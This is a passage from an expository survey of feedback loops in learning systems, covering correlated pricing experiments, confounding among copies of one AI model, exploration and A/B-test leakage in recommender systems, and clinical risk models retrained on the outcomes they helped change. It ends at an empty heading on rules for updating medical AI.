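where bᵢᵢ is the effect of the seller's own price, bᵢⱼ is the effect of rival j's price, and Aᵢⱼ is the assumed response of that rival. In the two-seller example, this becomes 1 + 3ρ < 4, or ρ < 1. At exactly 1, sellers with usual prices of 5.1 and 4.9 would swap prices after every batch and never settle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: if they moved only halfway each time, both would reach 5 after one batch.

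Light and Wang list several reasons why experiments might coincide. Marketplaces limit how often sellers can update prices, which encourages sellers to make updates in batches at the same times. Repricing services may change many clients' prices at once, and holiday sales affect everyone. A loose link between experiments raises prices modestly. For example, if shared software switches both sellers' chance of charging the higher price between 25% and 75%, spending half the time at each, then ρ is 0.25 and the price is 9% above the competitive level.

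The same problem affects advertising. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) points out that the measured effect of a campaign depends on which competitors are running experiments at the same time.

### Who would break the coincidence

Sellers can remove the bias by randomizing their prices independently of one another instead of alternating them on a fixed schedule, even if they all change prices at the same times. Over 100 periods, chance alone would still produce correlations of around 0.1 between their prices, but these average out if the experiments continue.

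Logging the rival's price also works unless the two prices always move together, as heat and weather did in the thermostat's log. If the prices have a correlation of 0.9, the estimated effect of the seller's own price has about five times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated.

The incentives for these two remedies differ. The table gives the long-run results for the two-seller example, starting from ρ = 0.9.

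| Design | Price of A | Price of B | Revenue of A | Revenue of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither logs the other's price | 4.76 | 4.76 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Only A logs the other's price | 3.60 | 4.39 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| Both log | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| A randomises independently, neither logs | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Seller A gains by logging B's price, because it corrects its estimate while B still overcharges. B then gains by logging too, and both end up earning less than before. Independent randomisation corrects both sellers' estimates at once, so A would lose 11% of its revenue by adopting it. At ρ = 0.25, logging would also reduce A's revenue slightly. Light and Wang give one example in which a seller loses about 6% by observing its rival's price and another in which it gains 0.3%.

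Sellers would rarely know enough about the market for this calculation. But Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", and Douglas and colleagues note that persistent randomness is suboptimal for the firm that uses it. Customers benefit most from independent experiments, so a regulator has a clearer reason to require them than firms have to run them. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found in a simulated market for battery operations that a regulator may be able to prevent seemingly collusive outcomes by enforcing decentralised learning or intervening while the algorithms learn.

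### Several copies of one model

Copies of one AI model that learn in the same environment could face a similar problem. If they choose deterministically and receive the same inputs, they act in unison, like the UCB sellers. When there are many copies, even weak correlations between their actions can distort their estimates. Suppose each of 100 copies raises a shared outcome by 1 per unit of action, and their actions have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.05. A copy that regresses the outcome on its own action would estimate an effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, instead of the true 1.

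There appears to be no direct evidence yet that this kind of confounding has misled copies of a deployed model. The closest studies examine related difficulties:

- *Look Back* (2026) tied the rewards of several learners together. As their number grew, each found it harder to identify the effect of its own action. The proposed remedy is to condition on the others' observed contributions, much as a seller can log its rivals' prices.
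- *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation collapsed as exploration increased among agents that shared one neural network. This concerns cooperation, though, and not biased estimates of an action's effect.
- *Environment Duels* (2026) asked language models to design test environments and found that independent authors often converged on the same mechanics. Models that choose their own experiments might therefore choose similar ones, even without sharing data.

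Separate random draws for each copy would make their probes independent, but a company that updates all copies at once may also need to know what happens when they change together. If the independent probes are recorded in a shared log, the company can estimate both the effect of changing one copy and the effect of changing all of them. In the pricing example, the estimated effects would be −2 for a seller's own price and +1 for its rival's, which add up to −1 if both prices rise together.

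## Recommender systems that learn from what they chose to show

A recommender system gets no data on items it doesn't display, whereas a seller gets a sales figure for every price it charges, even if the figure is zero. The system picks a few items from a large collection, arranges them on a screen, logs the clicks and retrains on the log. The retrained model then picks the next items. The clicks therefore depend on what users like, but also on which items the system displayed and where it put them.

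Large platforms usually choose items in two stages. A model that needs little computation reduces up to billions of items to a small set of candidates, and a model that needs more computation ranks those. In *Improving the process for large-scale recommender systems*, Smith (2026) interviewed the researcher Haruka Kiyohara, who points out that the platform observes rewards only for the final ranking. The first model therefore gets no direct feedback on its choice of candidates.

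### How the worse item keeps the top slot

Position bias is users' tendency to click more on items near the top of a page, whatever those items are. Suppose a page has two slots. Every user looks at the top slot, but only 40% look at the lower one. Of the users who look at each item, 10% click on A and 12% click on B, so B is better.

In the first week, A happens to be on top for 65% of users. Its click rate per display is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 4% = 7.9%, while B's is 0.35 × 12% + 0.65 × 4.8% = 7.3%. The system retrains every week on all the data so far and ranks items by this rate, so it now puts A on top for everyone.

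| Week | A's click rate that week | B's click rate that week | A's rate in the whole log | B's rate in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

A's apparent lead grows from 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points without any change in what users like. If A had been on top for 60% of users in the first week, B would have had a slight lead and kept the top slot instead.

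Recording the positions would help, because both items appeared in both slots during the first week. But a system that retrains only on recent data soon loses that information. From the second week on, each item always appears in the same slot, so the effects of item and position can't be separated, like those of heat and weather in the thermostat's log. The rates of 10% and 4.8% are consistent with the true explanation, but also with one in which position has no effect and A is about twice as appealing as B.

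Swapping the two items' positions for a random sample of users would distinguish between these explanations. With 4,000 swaps, the standard error of B's click rate in the top slot is about 0.5 points, small enough to detect a difference of 2 points. In this case the swaps would even increase total clicks, from 14.8 to 16 per 100 users. If B's true rate were 8%, they would lose 1.2 clicks per 100 users, or 48 over the 4,000 swaps.

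According to the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), the loop can also be useful when it brings a good item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item's popularity comes from its quality or from the system's recommendations.

### From simulated users to a live platform

An early simulation, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), compared a single round of training with repeated retraining. It used communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user chose one item. The choice depended on how much the user expected to like an item, multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place therefore had about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place.

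Chaney and colleagues tested four common methods, including matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from past choices, and recommending whatever was popular. They compared these with random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true preferences. In some runs the system trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In others it retrained in each of the last 90 rounds.

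To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When the recommender was trained only once, this overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated retraining, all four methods pushed it above that level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in how much users liked their items. Users who got less value from their choices generally showed more of this excess similarity.

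Recommender systems may not always narrow individual choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) applied a model of the loop to data from online retail and music streaming. As people relied more on recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied, while overall demand often concentrated on popular items. The outcome depended on the recommender and the market.

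Direct evidence from live platforms is less common. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking score of these videos for a random 10% of users until one appeared in the user's feed. The boost put at most one of these videos into a feed that averages about 400 videos a day.

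The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Night usage was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group that week, and total usage was 2.18% higher. Total usage stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, and night usage was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. In their account, the system had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and routine feedback was too weak to change its policy. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system kept recommending related content after the campaign.

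The randomised comparison is good evidence that a tiny change to the feed had lasting effects, but the explanation is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in treated users' recommendations rose by only about 0.6% relative to the control group, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. Treated users also watched more at night, which could account for some of the shift because people may prefer different videos then.

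### Weighting clicks by the chance of display

If a system chooses what to display at random, with known probabilities, analysts can correct for unequal exposure afterwards. In inverse propensity weighting, they divide each logged click by the probability that the system would show that item to that user. A click on an item that had a 10% chance of being shown counts as ten clicks.

Suppose a platform shows each visitor either a football clip or a recipe. Half of its 2,000 visitors are football fans, and it shows the clip to 90% of fans and 10% of the others.

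| Item | Visitors | Chance of display | Displays | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 1,000 fans | 0.9 | 900 | 360 | 400 |
| Clip | 1,000 others | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Recipe | 1,000 fans | 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 250 |
| Recipe | 1,000 others | 0.9 | 900 | 225 | 250 |

The weighted clicks give the correct rates for all visitors, which are 450/2,000 = 22.5% for the clip and 500/2,000 = 25% for the recipe. The recipe is therefore the better choice for a front page that everyone sees. The clip has the higher plain click rate, 36.5% compared with 25% for the recipe, because most of the people who saw it were fans.

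The method needs overlap, which means that every group must have some chance of being shown the clip. If the platform never showed the clip to people who aren't fans, their row would contain no clicks to weight, and the estimate would be 20% whether those people disliked the clip or loved it. A ranking system without randomness never has overlap, so engineers have to add randomness before they collect the data.

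Small probabilities cause trouble well before they reach zero. If an item has a true click rate r and each of n visitors sees it with probability p, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(r/p − r²)/n.

For a click rate of 5% and 10,000 visitors, this gives:

| Chance of display | Expected displays | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
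| 0.01 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 7.1 |

In the last row, a single click raises the estimate by 10 percentage points, and about 60% of the time there is no click. Analysts can limit such jumps by capping the weights, but this biases the estimate. With a cap of 100, the estimate in the last row would average 0.5% instead of 5%.

Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could make users' choices less alike and more valuable to them, even with repeated retraining. Experience at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, suggests that weighting is not always enough. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinEqualizer* that if a system badly underrates new items, it hardly displays them, so the next training set contains even less data about them. They conclude that correcting the logged data is then not enough and the system has to display more new items.

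### When varied users are enough

Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary if users differ enough. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) analyse a system that chooses between two options for each user. For a user with feature vector x, the expected reward of option i is xᵀβᵢ, where each option has its own unknown weights βᵢ.

A greedy system picks option 1 when xᵀ(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive and option 2 when it is negative. Its estimates thus divide users into two groups, and each option gets data from only one of them. Both options still get enough excitation if users vary in every direction within any group that such a division could produce. Bastani and colleagues call this covariate diversity. Formally, there must be a λ₀ above zero such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

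E[xxᵀ · 1(xᵀu ≥ 0)]

is at least λ₀. The factor 1(xᵀu ≥ 0) equals 1 for users on one side of the division and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose users have two independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the system gives option 1 to users whose first feature is +1, that group still includes both values of the second feature. The matrix for this group is half the identity matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, and no other division gives a lower value. The condition therefore holds, and Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy learning achieves the best possible rate of regret when it does.

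The condition fails if the features include a constant, which represents an option's basic appeal to everyone. The vector x is then (1, x₁, x₂), and u = (−1, 0, 0) selects no users, so the matrix is zero. As in the pricing case, a system that estimates an option is worse for everyone never tries it, however varied the users are.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to three or more options. If the estimated weights of a third option lie midway between those of the other two, its predicted reward is always the average of theirs and never the highest, so the system never shows that option. Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy learning can still succeed by chance in such cases, but when it fails, regret grows in proportion to time.

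Other results also support relying on natural variety. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan and colleagues, 2018) shows that when an adversary chooses the features, adding a little random noise to them is enough to make the greedy algorithm's regret per round shrink over time. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under such diversity conditions, greedy learning almost matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve on average over the possible parameters.

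Greedy learning also does well in tests. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared algorithms on labelled datasets, showing each algorithm only the reward of the option it chose. Bastani and colleagues put the number of datasets at 524, from fields including medicine and language. An algorithm that favours uncertain options came first overall, and a greedy one was a close second.

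However, such datasets have a fixed list of options, while a large platform receives new items every day. Varied users can help a system learn how tastes relate to features that many items share, such as topic or style, but not the particular appeal of a new item that nobody has seen. The case against exploration is therefore strongest for a short, stable list of options and weakest for new content.

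Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise called Greedy-First. The system starts without exploring and keeps testing whether the data on each option are varied enough for its estimates to converge at the best possible rate. If the test fails, the system switches to an algorithm that explores. Its operators could also drop the neglected option then.

### What live platforms gained from exploration

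Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran several experiments on one of Google's short-video services, which has billions of users. In one, they reserved slots for new and little-known videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete with all the others. They then counted how many videos went on to succeed without the reserved slots.

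| Change | Traffic and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved slots for new and little-known videos | 5% of users and videos, up to three months | 48% to 54% more videos passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions |
| Random removal of part of the collection | 5% of traffic per group, four weeks | Fewer satisfied daily users, with a growing loss |
| Ranking that favours uncertain videos more often | 0.3% of traffic per group, six weeks | 1.2% to 2.6% more positive reactions to new videos, and more satisfied daily users |
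| Training on data from an exploring system | 5% of traffic, three months | A growing gain in user satisfaction |

The reserved slots clearly helped more videos succeed. To link this to users' satisfaction, Su and colleagues rely on the removal experiment, in which satisfaction fell roughly in line with the number of discoverable videos. This evidence is indirect, because removing random videos is not the exact reverse of discovering new ones. Su and colleagues present the benefit of a larger collection as a hypothesis. The experiment on training data gives more direct evidence. Both groups got recommendations without exploration, but the model trained with exploratory data did better.

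Later work at Google tried to waste less of the exploration traffic. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, which Google has deployed, where new items compete only with each other for displays reserved for them. A model predicts how many displays each item needs before the main recommender can take over. Items likely to succeed anyway get fewer displays, and those with poor prospects get displays in proportion to users' reactions.

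In a long-term comparison at Pinterest, one group of users sees only content created before the experiment began. The other group also sees new content, but loses an equal amount of randomly chosen content, so both collections are the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that exploration does some harm in the short term, but later gains in user retention outweigh it. The number of extra successful sessions due to new content was 24% higher in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% higher elsewhere, though total sessions grew by much less.

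The comparison measures the value of having new content at all, so exploration explains only part of the result. Results for individual changes on one part of the site show more clearly what helped. A separate pool of promising new items raised engagement with little-explored content by about 17%, and better inputs to the ranking model raised it by 18.5%. For example, engineers randomly hid items' engagement history during training so that the model relied more on their content.

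A ranking bonus for rarely displayed items added only about 3%. The bonus was α/√(1 + β × displays), where α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. If β is 0.01, the bonus falls to half its initial size after 300 displays. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that reducing the model's bias against new items lowers the need for such explicit exploration, and so reduces the short-term losses it causes.

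### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Su and colleagues note that A/B tests often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. This is partly because exploration does reduce engagement in the short term, but the test can also hide the benefit of exploration if both versions train on the same data.

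Suppose a greedy system on its own would get stuck at a click rate of 10%. A second version uses 1% of its displays to explore untested items, which get clicks 5% of the time. The items it discovers raise the click rate on its other displays to 12%, so its overall rate is 11.93%. If both versions train on a shared log, the greedy one also learns about these items and reaches 12%. In a test comparing the two versions, exploration therefore appears to lower the click rate by 0.07 percentage points, even though adopting it for everyone would raise the rate by 1.93 points compared with the greedy system on its own.

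*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal occurs in a standard model of repeated choice. When a greedy algorithm shares data with one of several common exploring algorithms, its regret stays below a constant instead of growing in proportion to time, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The greedy algorithm then looks better in the test, although the exploring algorithm would do better if the platform used it for everyone. The test still identifies the better algorithm when the other is worse because it explores too much.

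A live Google test that assigned whole countries to one version or the other provides evidence of such leakage. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that users in untreated countries engaged more with recently published content if their country's viewing habits overlapped more with those of treated countries. This suggests that data from the treated countries changed recommendations elsewhere, though Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

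Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the leakage. For example, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes weighting training records by how likely each version was to produce them.

| Design | How it limits leakage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version learns only from its own users | Models get worse with less data, perhaps unequally |
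| Separate users and items | Each group also sees only its own items | Users choose from a smaller collection |
| Assignment by cluster | Similar users, such as those in one country, get the same version | Estimates are less precise, and some data still leak |
| Weighted training | Each version gives less weight to data it would rarely have produced | The required probabilities are hard to estimate |

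Su and colleagues separated both users and items to count successful videos. Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against this design for Pinterest because they considered that dividing every type of content across the whole site would take too many resources, and because users who see only a fraction of the content behave differently than they would with all of it. Pinterest uses ordinary A/B tests to measure engagement with little-explored items, alongside its long-term comparison. Leakage makes these tests understate an improvement, but Gudmundsson and colleagues found the effect minimal.

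Li and colleagues suggest an easier check that uses the gradual rollouts many companies already run. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, that version is probably the wrong choice. In the example above, the average click rate would eventually drop from about 12% to 10% as the greedy version took over and discoveries stopped.

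## Clinical risk models retrained on patients they helped to treat

A hospital's risk model, unlike a recommender system, gets an outcome for every case. But if doctors acted on the model's warning, the outcome no longer shows how dangerous the patient's condition was.

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, and doctors give an intensive treatment to everyone whose estimated risk is at least 25%. Every year, 100 patients arrive with the same pattern of warning signs. The treatment lowers their risk of dying from 40% to 20%. The developer trains the first version of the model on records of untreated patients, then retrains it each year on the latest year's records.

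| Year | Estimated risk | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | No | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2, after the first retraining | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3, after the second retraining | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Because the warning works in the first year, the first retraining removes it, and 20 patients whom the treatment would have saved die in the second year. Keeping the old records when retraining only delays the mistake. The estimated risk then falls more gradually, from 40% to 30%, 26.7%, 25% and 24%, so doctors withhold the treatment in year 5 and in every fourth year after that.

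The first year's warning is a self-defeating prediction, because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the reality it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) credits the concept to Perdomo and colleagues and traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is a performative utterance because saying it is how one apologizes.

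Retraining can also converge on one estimate instead of alternating. If doctors treat a share of the group equal to its estimated risk r, the death rate is 0.4 − 0.2r, which equals r when r is one third. Researchers call such a model performatively stable because retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged. Its prediction is correct, but two thirds of the group go without a treatment that would halve their risk of death.

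### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a similar error that nearly reached patients in the 1990s. A large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

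Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that learned to rate asthma patients as low risk might have kept them out of hospital, without the care that had protected them.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression, even though it had learned the same false lesson about asthma, because they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. A neural network might contain similar errors that no one would notice.

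Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

In this case, doctors' usual practice had hidden the danger before any model was in use. A retrained model's own warnings can hide a danger, possibly in a pattern that no doctor would recognise as wrong. Editing the model also requires knowledge from outside the data. Doctors knew that asthma should not lower the risk, but nearly all the patients with asthma had received intensive care, so their records could not show how high the risk would be without it.

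In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under the usual care. The model needs repair before it guides treatment, because treatment decisions depend on what would happen if the care changed.

### Simulated intensive care units

Adam, Chang and colleagues warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) that unintended feedback loops between a model and its future data can make the model worse. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of such effects with simulations based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston.

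An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the steps. The researchers divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on the first to predict deaths. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. In the next period, they took a fixed share of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged and changed their outcome from death to survival, as if doctors had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

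Retraining the model once reduced its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm, by 9% to 39%. The largest loss occurred in the Boston data, even though only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. Specificity there fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms per 100 survivors rose from 56 to 73. The losses levelled off after one or two rounds of retraining, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

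Another assumption in the simulation may partly explain why so few rescues did so much damage. Among the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk, 1% died of neglect because staff relied on the rating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model's influence. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%, the simulation saves about 4.5 flagged patients and adds about 4 deaths among those rated as low-risk. These unexpected deaths use up much of the 10% of deaths that the model is allowed to miss, so the threshold has to fall and false alarms increase. This would also fit the finding that when the share of correct warnings that saved a life rose tenfold, to 50%, the average loss of specificity over all retrainings grew only from 20% to 31%.

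Models can also damage each other's data. In a second scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and later developed one that predicted death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, so the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been with unaffected records. In a third scenario, two models ran at the same time, and treatment prompted by one changed the condition on which the other had based its prediction. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

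Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One recorded whether doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other excluded the patients for whom doctors had acted. Both helped in some respects, but neither restored the specificity lost through retraining. The simulation cannot show how fast real models deteriorate, because hospitals rarely know how often doctors follow a warning or how often following it helps.

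### Good accuracy as a sign of harm

A model can also remain accurate because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

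Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the survival gap between the two groups widens and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

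The useful warning at the start of this section lowers the AUC instead. If the hospital also has 900 patients with a risk of 5%, saving 20 of the flagged patients reduces the AUC from 0.70 to 0.61. A manager who looked only at the AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where a model considers one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one:

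| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more useful as a warning against simple readings of the AUC than as a monitoring tool. Accuracy on historical data does not help identify harm either, because it is not one of the conditions for harm.

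Another common check is calibration, which means that about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved anyone's treatment. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

Poor calibration can therefore be a sign that a model is affecting patients, for better or worse. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Retraining removes this sign because the new version correctly predicts 20%. The hospital keeps withholding the therapy, and both calibration and AUC look good from then on.

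### When the effect of a prediction is identifiable

To avoid these errors, a developer has to separate the danger of a patient's condition from the effect of the warning. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine when existing records make this possible. In a simple version of their model, the outcome is

y = αx + βŷ + noise,

where x is the severity of the patient's condition, ŷ is the prediction, α is the direct effect of the condition and β is the effect of the prediction through what doctors do.

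Suppose α = 1, β = −0.5 and the model always predicts ŷ = x. The records then show y = 0.5x. These records fit both the true explanation and one in which the condition is half as dangerous (α = 0.5) and warnings have no effect (β = 0). The regulator with a fixed feedback rule had the same problem. A hospital that believed the second explanation might switch the model off, and y would double.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a prediction's effect on the outcome cannot be identified if the patient's data completely determine the prediction, because overlap then fails. Giving the learner the old predictions as an extra input does not solve this and can make matters worse. In an experiment with census data and simulated effects, a learner with this input attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When a different model made the predictions, that learner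 had larger errors than one without the input.

Randomness in the predictions restores overlap, meaning that similar patients can receive different predictions. The effect of a prediction can then be identified for any value the random process could have produced for a given patient. With 200,000 records, a little noise was enough. Randomness in the doctors' decisions can also make the effect identifiable, provided the prediction affects the patient only through those decisions.

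A sharp threshold can make it possible to estimate a treatment's effect without any randomness. Patients with estimated risks of 24.9% and 25.1% are almost equally ill, but only the second group triggers a warning. If the estimates are right and the warning leads to treatment that halves the risk, about 25% of patients just below the threshold die and about 12.5% of those just above it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. With 500 patients on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points.

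This estimate does not require doctors to follow the model perfectly. If they treat 80% of patients just above the threshold and 20% of those just below, the difference in death rates shrinks to 7.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the difference in treatment rates, 0.6, gives 12.5 percentage points again. The estimate is valid only if nothing else that affects survival changes at the threshold and staff do not adjust scores to move patients across it.

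The comparison gives the effect only for patients near the threshold. The treatment might work better, or not at all, for patients with a risk of 60%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues can extend the result to all patients only by assuming that the prediction adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the patient's condition. They recommend changing a model in small steps, because conclusions become less reliable as the new model's predictions move further from the old model's.

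They also describe a third possibility. If the condition has a linear effect on the outcome but the prediction is a nonlinear function of the condition, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the prediction. This method requires knowing the shape of the direct effect, much as an engineer who relies on a more complex feedback rule has to know the order of the process. Doctors have little reason to be confident that they know that shape for a disease.

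All these results assume that the prediction for one patient does not affect another patient. This assumption fails when a flagged patient takes the last intensive care bed. The results also require hospitals to store each prediction alongside the outcome, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include these records.

### Learning without withholding care

Caruana and colleagues consider it usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect unbiased data. Hospitals therefore need other sources of evidence.

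Recording treatments is the least intrusive option, but a record of who received treatment is not enough. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients have a 60% risk of dying without treatment and the other half have a 20% risk, and doctors can tell them apart by signs that are not in the data. If doctors treat only the higher-risk half and 30% of them die, compared with 20% of the untreated patients, the treatment appears to increase the risk. Excluding treated patients from the training data would also be misleading, because the whole group's risk without treatment would appear to be 20% instead of 40%.

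The records are much more useful if a separate trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk. Doubling the death rate of treated patients gives 60%, their estimated risk without treatment, and averaging this with the 20% for untreated patients gives the correct 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this general kind, which predict outcomes under a specified treatment. The correction works only if the trial's result applies to the hospital's own patients.

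A threshold comparison does not take care away from anyone, since patients just below the threshold would have gone untreated anyway. If the comparison shows a large benefit, the hospital has a reason to lower the threshold and can then repeat the comparison at the lower level.

Random assignment is easier to defend where doctors are in equipoise, meaning that they are uncertain which option is better. If treatment halved the risk of death for patients whose risk is near 25%, a trial with 100 patients in each group would show a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, and the untreated group would have 12 or 13 extra deaths. With 500 patients in each group, the estimate would be more precise, but there would be about 62 extra deaths. Such a trial therefore needs a rule for stopping early. Uncertainty about patients near the threshold would not justify withholding treatment from those at much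 higher risk.

Hospitals can also randomise access to the model and leave every treatment decision to the doctors. In a cluster randomised trial, only some randomly chosen caregivers have access. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. If hospitals only compared outcomes before and after deployment, they could mistake a general improvement in care for an effect of the model.

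In a staggered rollout, every hospital eventually receives the model, but in random order. The hospitals still waiting show what happens without it and supply training data that it has not yet influenced. Both advantages end when the last hospital adopts the model. A few hospitals could go without it for longer, but this becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates that the model helps.

Freezing the model would have prevented the extra deaths in the second year of the opening example. The frozen model keeps estimating a 40% risk and doctors keep treating, so 20 patients die each year instead of alternating between 20 and 40. The estimate is twice the recorded death rate, but it is correct for untreated patients. However, a frozen model cannot respond to real changes. If a new vaccine cut the untreated risk to 10%, doctors would keep giving an intensive treatment to patients whose risk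 was below their own threshold for it. The death rate would fall to 5%, but doctors could not tell from the records alone whether the disease had become milder or the treatment more effective.

### Rules for updating medical AI

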